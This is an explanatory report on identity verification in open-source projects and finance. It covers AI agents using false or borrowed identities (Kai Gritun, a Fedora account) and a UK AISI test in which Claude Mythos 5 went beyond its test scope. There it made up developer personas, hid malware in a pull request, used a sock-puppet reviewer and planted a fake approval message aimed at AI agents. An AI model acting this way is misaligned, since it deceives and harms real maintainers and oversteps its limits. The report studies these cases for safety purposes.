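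Kernel maintainers agreed to drop the label on 8 October 2026. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, argued that contributors should understand their code whatever tools they use. AI agents still may not add a sign-off, so a human must review the code and take responsibility for it. But a sign-off is only text, and an agent posing as a human could write one. The rule gives honest developers clear instructions for their agents and gives the project a reason to remove anyone who breaks it.

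### A replacement for the kernel's key signing

Linux kernel developers who want to join the project's "web of trust" need two existing developers to sign their keys. *Decentralized Trust Infrastructure at LF*, by the Linux Foundation's LF Decentralized Trust, identifies two problems with this system. The record of who signed whose key must be public, so it exposes people's relationships. The process is also manual, which may be acceptable for the kernel but is hard to justify for thousands of smaller projects.

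The proposed replacement would let developers issue digital statements about each other, and let the project confirm membership without publishing all the relationships between them. It would build on personhood credentials, which prove that the holder is a real and distinct person. Affinidi, a company helping to build the system, says its chief executive and a senior kernel maintainer took part in a demonstration in February 2026.

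Reed, Gore and Montgomery (2026) argued in *Cryptographic Proofs of Personhood*, a talk at a Linux conference on 7 October, that the technology was ready for the kernel project to adopt. All three work for organisations involved in it, and kernel maintainers were due to examine a version the next day. The talk cited the XZ attack and North Korean developers working under false identities. Proof that each account belongs to a different person would help against accounts like Kumar, Ens and Jansen if one person ran them all, but would help less against a team with enough real people, or against one real person who spends two years earning trust before attacking.

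### Should contributors have to prove their legal identity?

The main argument for requiring legal identity is that contributors could be held accountable. If Jia Tan had been a verified person, investigators would have had someone to look for, and other projects could have refused to work with that person. The accounts that supported Jia Tan would also have needed their own verified identities. An agent that can invent a plausible developer in minutes would find it harder to produce a matching passport and a living person, so an identity check would remove much of the advantage that AI gives someone who wants many false contributors.

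That advantage matters less to a government, which can issue genuine documents in any name. Other attackers can use stolen details or pay a real person to pass the check, as they do at banks. They can also take over the account of a developer who passed it years ago. In each case, the project might trust the contributor more than before and review their code less carefully.

Identity checks would also keep out some honest contributors. Someone who writes software for evading censorship may be unable to risk having their name in a database, however carefully the project protects it. Others lack acceptable documents or use a name that doesn't match their documents. Many would not bother to upload a passport to correct one line of code.

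Identity checks look easier to justify for the few people who can publish a release that millions of computers will install, because the potential harm is much greater and far fewer people would have to be checked. A foundation could verify them privately and tell the project only that it had done so, which would let them keep their public pseudonyms. But a maintainer who refused would have to give up release rights, and a small project might have nobody to replace them. Even a verified maintainer should need an independent second person to approve a release, since proof of identity doesn't show what someone plans to do with the code.

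## What happened when agents used false or borrowed identities in open-source projects?

In 2026, AI agents worked in open-source projects under the name of a developer who seems never to have existed and through the account of an established Fedora contributor. In a British government test, an agent working in open-source projects used several names that it made up along the way. The apparently invented developer's code was good enough for maintainers of well-known projects to accept.

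### A newcomer called Kai Gritun

A GitHub account in the name of Kai Gritun appeared on 1 February. Within two weeks it had opened 103 pull requests in 95 repositories (stores of project code), as Gooding reported in *AI Agent Lands PRs in Major OSS Projects* for the security company Socket. Maintainers merged several into widely used tools, including Nx, which helps developers build large programs, and a plugin for ESLint, which checks JavaScript code for mistakes.

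The account reportedly got 23 commits into 22 projects. If each came from a separate pull request, maintainers had accepted about 22% of its 103 pull requests. That is far below the 90% in GitHub's September figures, but those figures may not reflect how projects treat strangers, and some of Kai Gritun's changes may still have been waiting for review. Jia Tan, by comparison, had four changes accepted in the first six months at XZ Utils. Kai Gritun contributed to many more projects but made only about one commit in each, and projects usually give commit access to people who have contributed to them for a long time.

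Kai Gritun was an AI agent, but nothing on its GitHub profile showed this, so the maintainers who merged its changes probably thought they were dealing with a person. One maintainer found out only because the agent emailed him to offer its services.

As far as anyone has shown, Kai Gritun was an invented persona. Most projects would accept that as an ordinary pseudonym, but maintainers were not told that the newcomer was software. This matters to a maintainer who spends an hour explaining a mistake in the hope that a beginner will become a regular contributor.

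TechNadu's *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection* reports that the agent emailed maintainers to ask for paid work, cited its merged changes as proof of competence and offered services related to cryptocurrency. TechNadu calls this "reputation farming". The practice isn't fraudulent in itself, since honest freelancers also contribute to famous projects and tell clients about it. But a client who sees changes in 22 projects may assume months of human work, when the account was two weeks old. It is unclear whether anybody paid the agent.

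The agent's own email exposed it, not code review. GitHub's later limit on open pull requests would hardly have slowed the agent, because it averaged only about 1.1 pull requests per repository.

It isn't clear from the public evidence who set the agent up or how closely that person directed it. TechNadu says the agent created the account itself, which would have broken GitHub's ban on registration by bots. A person could just as easily have registered the account, chosen the name and told the agent to find customers. In that case, the agent was only carrying out a human's idea for the persona. The case is good evidence that an agent can quickly build a reputation under an invented name, but we can't infer much from it about whether agents choose to do so.

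### An established account at Fedora

On 27 May, Adam Williamson, who works on quality assurance for Fedora, wrote to a contributor whose account had been handling bug reports strangely. He copied the message to two of Fedora's public mailing lists, and the discussion there is the best record of the case.

Williamson went through everything the account had done in Fedora's bug tracker that year. Its activity in January looked legitimate. On 7 April it changed the severity and priority of a bug for no obvious reason, and on 12 May it assigned a bug to itself for the first time. It later assigned itself dozens more, although it lacked the rights to fix them in Fedora. Anyone reading those reports would have thought somebody able to solve the problem was working on it.

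The account also closed reports too early, for example as soon as it had proposed a fix to the project that wrote the software. It dismissed others as not being bugs, sometimes with a comment that mostly repeated the report. In one case it confidently blamed a computer's firmware and recommended a driver that Williamson considered difficult and potentially problematic to install.

The most serious problem concerned Anaconda, Fedora's installer. Williamson found that a maintainer had objected to an incorrect fix but merged it after repeated AI-generated justifications overwhelmed him. Tutorial of Life (2026), a blog, quotes the project's note reversing a change to the list of start-up options that the installer preserves. Williamson's messages confirm the merge, but the blog is a weaker source for the reversal.

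LWN's *AI agent runs amok in Fedora and elsewhere* adds that several other projects received pull requests and accepted some of them. According to The Context (2026), a small website, the targets included a desktop tool that grants programs higher privileges and a tool for openSUSE's build system. It points out that all of these would be valuable to an attacker, though an agent working through a Linux distribution's bug list would come across such programs anyway. Williamson stressed that nothing he had found so far looked outright malicious.

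#### Who was using the account?

The account holder replied the same day. He said that somebody had compromised his credentials, that he had not performed the agent's actions, and that he had regained access. Williamson noticed that the GitHub account the man now called his official one was an hour old. The man's recent emails also read differently from his earlier ones and had different technical headers.

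Williamson set out three possibilities and said he wasn't qualified to choose between them. The account holder might be telling the truth, he might have been running the agent all along, or an attacker might still control his email and be writing the replies. Williamson apologised for any offence the second possibility might cause.

If the first explanation is right, this was an account takeover, and the agent acted under a real person's name without his consent. Under the second, the agent worked through its own user's account, much as Ana's assistant might, and the only false claim about identity came afterwards. Under the third, the denial was also impersonation. Better login security would address a takeover, but not a contributor who gives his own agent too much freedom.

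The account holder offered to mark everything he had personally checked with a code word. But an attacker who controlled his email could have made the same offer, so Fedora would need to confirm his identity another way, such as a call from a member who already knew him.

Several headlines overstate the evidence. It's FOSS's *An AI Agent Infiltrated Fedora's Bug Tracker and Wreaked Havoc* describes a hijacked account, and Linuxiac's *Fedora Account Compromise Raises AI Agent Supply Chain Concerns* puts the compromise in its title. LWN's summary more cautiously calls the agent "allegedly rogue".

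It is also unproven that the agent acted on its own. Williamson inferred from the style of the comments and the pattern of activity that an agentic system was involved. The inference is plausible, since few people would reassign so many unrelated bugs by hand. But a person could have chosen the bugs and pasted in a model's answers. Only records of the model's instructions and actions would show which decisions were left to it.

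#### What the borrowed name was worth

The Context reports that LWN concluded an agent using an account with a legitimate history has a good chance of persuading busy maintainers. The Fedora case supports this only in part. The pull requests that Williamson traced came from two separate GitHub accounts, and a member of the Anaconda team wrote that the team had seen what looked like "a new eager contributor". The established account gave the agent access to Fedora's bug tracker, but the agent's polite, plausible answers seem to have persuaded maintainers to merge the code.

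The same developer said the team had spent a lot of time reviewing these changes. The contributor's replies became a bit odd after a while, but the contributor never ignored a question or started a quarrel. The developer said the early stages of an attack like the one on XZ Utils might look very similar, but made clear that he wasn't accusing anyone of attempting one.

Williamson noticed the activity, reviewed the account's history and corrected the affected reports one by one. Fedora then revoked the account's group privileges, seven weeks after the first suspicious change. No automatic check is known to have stopped the activity.

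### A false developer in a government test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has a much fuller record of what its agents did. Between 25 and 28 July, it gave seven models a hacking challenge on two cyber ranges, simulated networks for such exercises. The agents worked alone in 122 runs. AISI let them use the open internet, mainly to download tools, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests.

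AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions that went beyond the scope of the test, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's own assessment attributes nine of those runs to its model Claude Mythos 5, according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
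| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 went out of bounds in about 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in about 3%. The 19 actions also include things like opening hidden network connections, so these percentages don't measure how often either model invents a person. The runs weren't fully independent either, because some agents found and used accounts and instructions that earlier agents had left on GitHub.

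#### The wrong target

The most serious run lasted 34.5 hours. According to Gooding, in *UK Cyber Test*, Mythos 5 searched the internet for words connected with the fictional network. Coincidental matches led it to two developers and a public project that had nothing to do with AISI. The agent decided that a computer inside the test would download the project's next update, so it set out to get malicious code into that update.

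The agent read up on the maintainers, collected their email addresses and created several accounts under false names. It used one of these, miraholt31, to submit a pull request that looked like an ordinary bug fix but concealed malicious code. It also emailed the developers under invented names and sent them files, some of which were harmful. AISI couldn't establish whether the developers opened any of the files.

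Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student at the University of Texas at Dallas, was the first to object. He warned the maintainer that the pull request contained malware, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, which draws on Reuters reporting. The agent denied it, altered the code and later claimed the malicious part had been left in by accident after private testing.

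The agent behind the first account then joined the discussion from a second, lbrandt-dev, posing as a user of the software who had independently reviewed the change and found nothing wrong. It waited between the two comments so that the second would read "as independent feedback rather than coordinated", according to a summary of the model's reasoning in a diagram from AISI's technical report, which Willison (2026) reproduces. The agent then used the first account to thank the second for its verification.

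Two people appeared to support the change and one opposed it. Demir told Reuters that he didn't realise he was arguing with AI agents and that the replies made him doubt his own conclusion. He ran the code in an isolated environment, used Claude to help evaluate it, and confirmed that it was malicious. The agent briefly gained control inside that environment but did not escape. The maintainer closed the pull request because it contained malware.

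Demir's test settled the matter because what the code did when he ran it didn't depend on who was speaking. The second account could easily contradict anything that was only his opinion.

#### Other false claims in the same test

In a separate run, GitHub suspended an account that Mythos 5 had used to publish malicious material. The agent posed as a human to appeal the suspension, according to Gooding. GitHub's terms allow only people to register accounts, and this appeal is perhaps the test's clearest example of the agent falsely claiming to be human.

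One agent left an account's credentials exposed, and agents in other runs took them over and used a shared repository as a message board. Several agents, each working on its own run, were using one account, the reverse of a sock puppet, so an investigator would have been wrong to assume that the account belonged to a single actor.

GPT-5.6 Sol registered accounts with six providers of internet services and got past four CAPTCHAs in the process, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Neither of its two actions involved deceiving a maintainer. Mythos 5 had also succeeded at an earlier sign-up, though more slowly. Together, these results suggest that CAPTCHAs no longer keep the strongest agents off live websites.

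### Did any of the false developers copy a real person?

Hyrax (2026) claims that the agent modelled some of its GitHub identities on real contributors. If that were right, the agent would have impersonated real people, and one of them might have found their name attached to malware.

AISI's public summary mentions only "fake online identities". The passages Willison quotes from the technical report are more specific, but they don't support Hyrax either. They describe emails under "fabricated personas" and a second account "masquerading as another human user". In context, the last phrase means that the account claimed to belong to a separate person, not that it impersonated a particular one. Hyrax doesn't name a contributor the agent copied, and none of the more detailed sources reports one.

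The agent probably invented all of these people, although it is hard to rule out that it borrowed a detail from somebody's profile. It also imitated an existing type of participant, an automated bot, in a false message telling any AI agent that read it that the pull request was approved and waiting to be merged. The message appears in the diagram that Willison reproduces.

The mistake about the target is easier to establish. The maintainer and Demir were both real people, and both had to deal with fake identities.

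### How much did the test conditions explain?

AISI admits that its own choices partly enabled the behaviour. According to Gooding, the prompt in the two most serious Mythos 5 runs wrongly put the challenge's intended starting point out of scope. SC Media explains that agents on the newer, harder range were given the prompt for the older one. An agent that took its instructions literally would have concluded that it had no permitted way to succeed.

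That could explain why the agent looked elsewhere, and AISI thinks that near-impossible tasks push models towards transgressive solutions. But some agents behaved this way even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the challenge as intended. A faulty prompt also can't fully explain why the agent invented a second reviewer and timed that reviewer's comments, since it could have decided to look beyond the range without doing either.

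Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone, which AISI says had not seemed necessary with models that their developers had trained to behave well. A clear ban would be easy to add, though it might not be enough. According to Henrys in *Anthropic AI agent created fake human identities*, OpenAI said that both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions involved using the internet in ways the prompt forbade.

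Willison calls the attacks "entirely unsurprising", given open internet access and disabled classifiers. He has a point about the hacking, because AISI had asked for it and removed the filters against it. But nobody had asked for social deception, and the classifiers target dangerous cyber requests, not lies about who is speaking. A released product with its filters on might have refused to write the malicious code, and then it would have had no use for a false reviewer. It might still invent a reviewer for harmless code that a maintainer was slow to accept.

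AISI found no clear sign of similar behaviour outside tests. This is only mildly reassuring, because Demir examined the pull request more carefully than most people would and still thought both accounts belonged to humans.

### Did Mythos 5 know that its targets were real?

Mythos 5's written reasoning gives mixed evidence about whether it believed its targets were real. At one point the agent judged it more likely that "GitHub is genuinely real", according to iTnews, but it still concluded that the developers were part of the exercise. Andrew Yoon, a researcher at the non-profit CivAI quoted by Henrys, saw "apparent awareness" that the target was a real person. In August, AISI couldn't say how far the agent believed it was in a fictional scenario.

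AISI then tested the question directly in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), starting from the moment just before the agent submitted its malicious code. An agent on a long task regularly condenses its earlier work into a summary, because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. The researchers added statements to that summary indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test, or that the agent was on the real internet. They let Mythos 5 continue for up to 50 turns on a simulated internet. In separate trials, they asked it whether the attack would harm a real person and whether the attack was within the scope of the test.

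After about four added statements, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when it carried on with the task, it still attacked in every observed trial, even with 16 statements added. When Järviniemi and colleagues tried a section headed with an instruction not to attack, Mythos 5 attacked in 3 of 25 trials (12%). With so few trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

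These results make it much harder to excuse the model's behavior as an honest misunderstanding. The model had the information it needed and could draw the right conclusion when asked, but its reasoning during the task often didn't address the question. Across the models tested, explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems appeared in only 11% to 57% of the runs in which a model attacked.

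When Mythos 5 did consider the maintainer, it often gave bad reasons for calling him simulated. For example, it took a file of instructions for Claude in his project as a sign that he was an AI agent, although human developers who use coding assistants keep such files too. The researchers compiled 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification, and Mythos 5 produced them more often than any other model they tested. All 15 favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was not real. Random mistakes would have pointed in both directions, so this pattern is fairly strong evidence of the biased reasoning that Anthropic had found in its own incident.

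Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked in situations where, if asked, they said an attack would harm real people. When the researchers instead asked whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and behavior was clear only for Mythos 5 and two other Anthropic models, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

The experiment has other limits. Everything after the starting point was simulated, and the prohibition appeared in a summary of earlier work, whereas a user would normally put it in the instructions. The researchers also counted continued attacks rather than invented people, so the results don't measure how often agents use false identities. But they suggest that asking an agent beforehand whether it would pose as someone else is a poor way to predict what it will do ten hours into a difficult task.

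### Anthropic's answer and a review still to come

Anthropic confirmed in August that its model had created the fake identities, and thanked AISI for its handling of the incident. Bot Mutiny reports that in October the company published its own analysis, which called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty". This adds some weight to AISI's account, because Anthropic could have blamed the misconfigured test instead.

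Newer models did better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about the reason, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). It could be improved training or awareness of being tested. In its earlier study of its own hacking incidents, Anthropic found no single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning, but it reported that such reasoning had become less common across its released models and suggested that updated training might be why. Järviniemi and colleagues saw no attacks by Opus 5.5 in their main experiment. They think this may be partly because the model suspected it was being tested.

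A model that behaves well because it suspects it is being tested may still deceive maintainers in everyday work on a small project, whereas one that has learned not to deceive people should behave just as well there. Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. Mythos 5 treated real people as props once it had decided that they were part of a hacking exercise.

AISI built 100 simulated scenarios to study the problem more broadly, and tested eight models for unrequested attacks on software outside their assigned challenge. It included GPT-6 Astra, which it had left out of the earlier experiment because the model often recognised the simulation. Of the later tests, this one is closest to the July incident. Like the earlier experiment, it measures attacks whether or not they involve an invented developer.

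In August AISI planned an independent review by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an organisation that evaluates AI models. By October AISI was giving METR the transcripts and the necessary access, but the review had not yet been published. Until then, the two detailed investigations come from the institute that set up the test and the company that made the model. Both have published findings that embarrass them, but an outside reviewer might still ask different questions.

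### Comparing the cases

| | Kai Gritun | Fedora | AISI test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity used | An invented developer | An established contributor's account and related new accounts | Several invented people |
| What the agent gained | Merged changes and a record to show clients | Control over bug reports and faulty code in the installer | Brief access to a student's isolated test environment |
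| What stopped it | Nothing known | A Fedora member's review, then loss of privileges | A student's warning and the maintainer's refusal |
| Main uncertainty | Who directed the agent | Who controlled the account and how much the agent did alone | How far the model believed its targets were simulated |

The AISI test is by far the best evidence that an agent will use a false identity against a real person without being told to. AISI wrote the prompt and recorded the agent's actions and reasoning, so it can show that the model invented the reviewer on its own. Kai Gritun's operator may have ordered the persona, and at Fedora nobody has established whether the agent had permission to use the account. Those two cases are better evidence of how projects respond to an agent than of what agents decide for themselves.

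The only agent known to have written malware got nothing merged, while the agent at Fedora, which may have had no bad purpose, got faulty code into an operating system's installer. Reviewers look hard for an attack once somebody has raised the alarm, but they are less prepared for a polite contributor who is wrong and can keep arguing indefinitely.

Requiring proof of legal identity at sign-up would have seriously hindered the agent in the AISI test, which needed several invented identities. At Fedora, it would have done little if an intruder had taken over a real contributor's account, and nothing if the contributor had been running the agent himself. Kai Gritun's operator could have passed the check and then handed the account to the agent. A rule requiring agents to identify themselves would have suited that case better, if the operator had been willing to obey it.

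All of these agents attracted attention, through an email, dozens of odd bug reports or hidden malware. An agent that submitted a few competent changes under a plausible name and never wrote to anyone would probably still look like a promising newcomer, so the known cases can't show how common such agents are.

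## Could digital credentials show who stands behind an account or an agent?

A maintainer who receives a good change from a stranger can judge the stranger only by a name and some code. A bank that receives a photograph of a driving licence has to work out whether the licence exists. A digital credential would give them better evidence because it carries a cryptographic signature, as a passport chip does. A government could sign Ana's name and date of birth. Another issuer could certify that she is one real person without revealing which one. Ana herself could authorise an AI agent to act for her up to a limit, in a form her bank can check.

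### A licence that the state signs

A mobile driving licence is a copy of Ana's licence data, signed by the issuing authority and kept on her phone. A growing number of US states offer one. The EU Digital Identity Wallet is a phone app that holds national identity data in the same way and can also hold documents such as education records. In the terms of *Digital identity wallets* (2025), a guide from the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), the organisation that vouches for the data is the issuer, Ana is the holder, and the bank is the relying party.

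A digital credential must first be issued to its holder. Romania's national EUDI Wallet will offer two ways to enrol, neither of which depends on a picture of a document. According to Biometric Update's *Romania sets January 14 launch for national EUDI Wallet*, people with the new Romanian identity card will be able to enrol from home by letting their phone read the card's chip and entering the card's PIN. People with the older card will have to prove their identity in person.

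The issuer then ties the credential to a device. As with a passkey, the wallet creates a pair of keys, and the issuer includes the public key in the data it signs. A thief who copies the credential to another phone can't use it without the private key, which stays in protected hardware. That hardware can be outside the phone. In BMI's *Ecosystem Architecture*, the German interior ministry's design, the wallet's provider keeps such keys in a security module that it runs.

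Selective disclosure lets Ana reveal one fact and hide the rest. In the commonest method, the issuer computes a fingerprint of each fact and signs the list of fingerprints:

Fingerprint = H(random number, name of the fact, value)

H is a hash function, which turns any input into a short string, or fingerprint, from which nobody can feasibly recover the input. When Ana buys wine, her wallet sends the signed list, the fact "over 18: yes" and its random number. The shop recomputes the fingerprint from the fact and the random number and finds it on the list. If the fingerprints didn't include random numbers, the shop could also discover her date of birth by trying each of the roughly 36,500 dates in the past century until one matched.

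When Ana applies to a bank, the bank sends her wallet a request with a fresh challenge. The European Commission's *Annex 2 high level requirements* requires the wallet to show her who is asking and for which facts, and to send them only after she approves. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2979* (2024), the wallet must also authenticate its user before it does anything else. The wallet signs the challenge with its private key. The bank checks the issuer's signature and the wallet's, and whether the credential has expired or been revoked by the issuer. The bank doesn't have to ask the issuer each time, which the EDPS considers an advantage because the issuer can't track where Ana uses her wallet.

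The services Ana visits might still track her, because the signature on the list stays the same. A shop and a library could compare records and recognise her as the same customer, even if she told both of them only her age. A study for Germany's consumer federation raised this objection to the German wallet, according to Biometric Update's *Germany’s EUDI Wallet push highlights Europe’s implementation gap*. An issuer can reduce the problem by supplying a batch of credentials that the wallet uses only once each. Two banks could still recognise Ana as the same customer, since both need her name.

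### What the signature can't fix

An image generator would not help an impostor pass this check, because the impostor would need the state's private key to forge a credential, or Ana's private key to use hers. The poor results of document-checking software in the US government's tests would no longer matter for customers who use a wallet.

If an impostor convinces the issuer that he is Ana, the issuer signs her real data together with the key on his phone, and the resulting credential will pass every bank's checks. One mistake at enrolment can therefore do more damage than one mistake at a bank. EU law sets the level of assurance for wallets at "high" for this reason, but the methods used to meet that level can change. Biometric Update reports that a clause in Germany's draft law would let a ministry approve further ways to verify people, and that critics fear it will bring back identification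 by video call. Video calls are vulnerable to injected images, which wallets are supposed to make irrelevant.

A thief who takes Ana's phone while it is unlocked still has to get into the wallet, but if he has watched her type the PIN, he can pass as her until she reports the loss and the issuer revokes the credential. Thomas Lohninger of the digital rights group epicenter.works worries that the phone becomes a single point of failure, according to Biometric Update's *EUDI Wallet deadline nears as Europe’s rollout picture remains uneven*. Expiry dates and revocation limit the damage, but only if somebody notices the theft.

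A wallet would make it easy for Ana's neighbour Luis to open an account for a stranger. An agent could fill in the application and would need Luis for perhaps ten seconds, to approve the request. He would then hand over the login.

Wallets are also voluntary, so banks must keep another route open, and impostors will choose it. This is less of a defeat than it sounds. Recall the bank with 10,000 fraudulent and 990,000 honest applications, whose stricter setting flagged 9,900 frauds but also 49,500 honest people. If 80% of the honest applicants use wallets, only 198,000 remain on the photograph route:

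Honest applicants flagged = 198,000 × 0.05 = 9,900

Half of the flagged applicants are now fraudsters, compared with 17% before. The bank can examine each of them properly, although many people on that route will have no suitable phone or documents.

### How many countries have delivered?

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1183* (2024) created the digital identity wallet and requires every member state to offer at least one by 24 December 2026. In September, Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported that three of the 27 member states had done so. Biometric Update, which also cites Euronews, names Italy, France and Finland as furthest along. Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) reported that a Latvian official, Gatis Ozols, said on 2 December that practically no country would meet the deadline.

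The two counts probably use different standards, since about three apps work but none is certified. Biometric Update's *EUDI Wallets on track for uneven launch and hesitant relying parties* reported that some countries have adapted apps that people already use, but that no national wallet appeared as certified on the European Commission's list in November. An executive at the identity company Signicat expected that the formal certification requirements might not all be met until late 2027.

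Germany plans to launch its wallet on 2 January, without pseudonymous logins at first. Romania plans a limited test version for 22 December and a public launch on 14 January. Latvia is aiming for the first half of 2027, and Sweden doesn't expect a wallet before 2028. The wallets also have to work with each other's services. At a test event in late 2025, 74% of 570 tests between participants' systems succeeded, according to Biometric Update's *EU Commission doubtful all member states will be able launch EUDI wallets*.

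Some private companies must accept wallets from 24 December 2027, according to Legal 500's *European Digital Identity Wallets* (2026). The EU's stricter rules on identifying bank customers start to apply five months earlier, so many banks will probably have to use, for a while, the exception in AMLA's draft that allows documents where electronic identification is unavailable.

### One person, many pseudonyms

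The maintainers of an open-source project rarely need Ana's name, but they might want to know whether two accounts that support a change belong to different people. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues, 2024) proposes a tool for this. An issuer gives each person at most one credential, which she can use at many services without the services or the issuer being able to connect her accounts.

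These requirements seem to conflict, since a service can't spot a duplicate without recognising the person. Cryptography resolves the conflict by making Ana recognisable within one service but not across services. Adler and colleagues leave the exact method open, and the following is a simplified version of one design. Ana's wallet picks a secret number, s. The issuer checks that she is a person who has not enrolled before and signs the secret without seeing it. For each service, the wallet then computes:

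Pseudonym = bˢ mod p

Here b is the service's number, p is a prime number that everybody uses, and "mod p" means the remainder after dividing by p. Suppose p is 23 and Ana's secret is 6. For a code-hosting site whose number is 5, her wallet computes 5⁶ = 15,625, which leaves a remainder of 8. For a forum whose number is 7, it computes 7⁶ = 117,649, which leaves 4. If the two sites compare their lists, they can't tell that the 8 and the 4 belong to the same person.

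If Ana tries to open another account at the code-hosting site, her wallet produces 8 again and the site refuses. Luis, whose secret is 9, gets 11 and can join. Ana can't make up a new secret, because the wallet must also supply a zero-knowledge proof that an issuer signed the secret used to compute the pseudonym. The proof doesn't reveal the secret itself. With numbers this small, anyone could find Ana's secret by trying every possibility, but real systems use numbers too large for that search to be feasible.

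The site learns that somebody holds a valid credential and whether that credential already has an account there. It doesn't learn whether the holder is honest, or whether she or her AI agent will use the account. The benefit is that each person can open only a limited number of accounts. A fraudster who wants 1,000 accounts gets one with his own credential and needs 999 other people for the rest. If the site accepts three issuers that don't compare their records, each person can have three accounts, and he needs only 333 helpers. A ban also becomes harder to escape, even for someone the site banned by mistake.

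### World ID and its regulators

The best-known attempt to issue such a credential is World ID, from Tools for Humanity, a company that OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman co-founded. A device called the Orb photographs a person's irises, converts the images into a code and compares it with the codes of everyone already enrolled. If it finds no match, the person's phone receives a World ID, which gives each service a different pseudonym. More than 10 million people had enrolled by 2025.

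The Orb looks at irises because checking that someone is new is much harder than matching one face with one licence:

Expected false matches = people already enrolled × false match rate

NIST allows a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 when a bank compares Ana's face with her own document. At that rate, a search among 10 million people would produce about 1,000 false matches for every honest newcomer. Reducing the expected number to 0.01 would require a rate of 1 in a billion. Irises vary more than faces, so they are better suited to a search of this size.

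Regulators in several countries have objected. Kenya suspended enrolment in August 2023, and in May 2025 its High Court ordered the deletion of the biometric data collected there. Spain's data protection authority ordered the company to stop collecting data in March 2024, after complaints that included some about the enrolment of minors. In December 2024 the Bavarian authority, which supervises the company in the EU, ordered it to provide a deletion procedure that complies with EU law, and the company appealed. In January 2025 Brazil's authority barred it from paying people for iris scans, saying that money could distort their consent.

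The company replies that it deletes the photographs from the Orb and splits each iris code into parts held by separate organisations, so that none of them can read it. This is much safer than keeping one database of irises. But World has to keep some record of Ana, or she could enrol again and receive another credential. A right to deletion therefore conflicts with any promise of one credential per person, and better encryption makes that conflict easier to tolerate but doesn't remove it.

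### Who would be left out, and who would be in charge

Some people may be unable to get a credential because they lack documents or a suitable phone, or have an injury that prevents a scan. Others will refuse to get one on principle. Adler and colleagues suggest several issuers that use different methods, so that a person who can't use one can try another. This helps, but each additional issuer may give the same person another credential. A service can also admit people without a credential on stricter terms, for example by limiting how much they can post, which seems fairer than excluding them.

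Privacy depends on more than cryptography. A site that receives an unlinkable pseudonym can still ask for an email address, and two sites that receive the same address can link the accounts. Someone writing under a repressive government would also have to trust that the issuer never saw the secret. Publishing the software for inspection makes that trust more reasonable, but a government could still require real names as well once every site has a field for a credential.

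If many services require the credential, an issuer that refuses or revokes it can shut a person out of much of the internet. Letting people choose among issuers, or appeal to someone other than the issuer, weakens that power. These safeguards may work less well in practice, because the most likely issuers are governments and large technology companies, which have the offices, devices and money to enrol millions of people.

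Resale is the most important objection where fraud is concerned. In 2023, before the public launch of World, the press reported that people were selling their accounts. Someone who enrolled for a small payment and doesn't want to use the services that require the credential loses little by selling it. Adler and colleagues reply that issuers can make credentials expire and services can ask holders to prove themselves again. A repeated face check would stop a buyer who has lost contact with the seller, but it would be less effective against a buyer who pays the seller every month.

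Even a limit that fraudsters can get around by renting credentials raises their costs. If a rented credential costs $20, 999 of them cost almost $20,000, which would make a scheme that earns $5 per account unprofitable. But a spy agency trying to get a backdoor into a widely used program could easily afford it.

### Following one token to the electricity company

Even with Ana's name and proof of personhood, the bank doesn't know what her AI assistant may do. "Know your agent" is the usual name for checks on which software is acting, who stands behind it and what that person has allowed. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) argues that agents should stop posing as their users and instead carry delegated authority that names both the user and the agent. The paper was written for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards.

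Ana's assistant asks the bank for permission to pay her $80 electricity bill. The bank sends Ana to its own login page, where she uses her passkey, sees the request and approves it. The bank then signs a token, a digital permit, and gives it to the assistant.

| Part of the token | Content |
|---|---|
| Who gave permission | Ana |
| Who may use it | Her assistant, identified by its own key |
| Where it works | Ana's bank only |
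| What it allows | Payments to the electricity company |
| Limit | $80 in total |
| Expiry | Midnight tonight |

The assistant presents the token with the payment and signs the request with its own key, so a thief who copied only the token couldn't use it. The bank checks the signatures, the payee, the expiry and how much of the limit is left. It refuses the payment if the assistant misreads the bill and asks for $800. It also refuses a second payment of $80, because the first used up the limit. The limit has to apply to the total, since ten payments of $80 would otherwise add up to $800.

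If Ana changes her mind, she can cancel the permission in her banking app. The assistant's next payment attempt will fail because the bank looks up the token before paying. A service that checks only the signature would keep accepting the token until it expired, so such services should use tokens that last minutes rather than months. Cancelling doesn't recover money already sent, but the bank's records show that the assistant made the payment with Ana's permission. By contrast, South notes that today's logs often don't show whether the user or the assistant acted.

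In PYMNTS's *Regula Warns Digital Identity Has a Human Problem*, Henry Patishman of the identity verification company Regula says an assistant's permissions should be precise, time-limited and easy to revoke. For example, an assistant might be allowed to pay recurring bills but not to open an account. Regula sells identity checks, but his advice is sensible and would have protected Ana from the assistant that reset her password without asking.

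If every small action needs approval, Ana may receive dozens of requests a day and start approving them without reading them. If she approves broad permissions in advance, the assistant can do more than any one task needs. South also points out that an agent may hand part of a job to other agents. If it passed an $80 permission to two of them and nobody tracked the total, they could spend $160. According to South, current standards work well when one organisation controls both the agents and the services, and much less well across organisations.

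### What Visa, Google and the others sign

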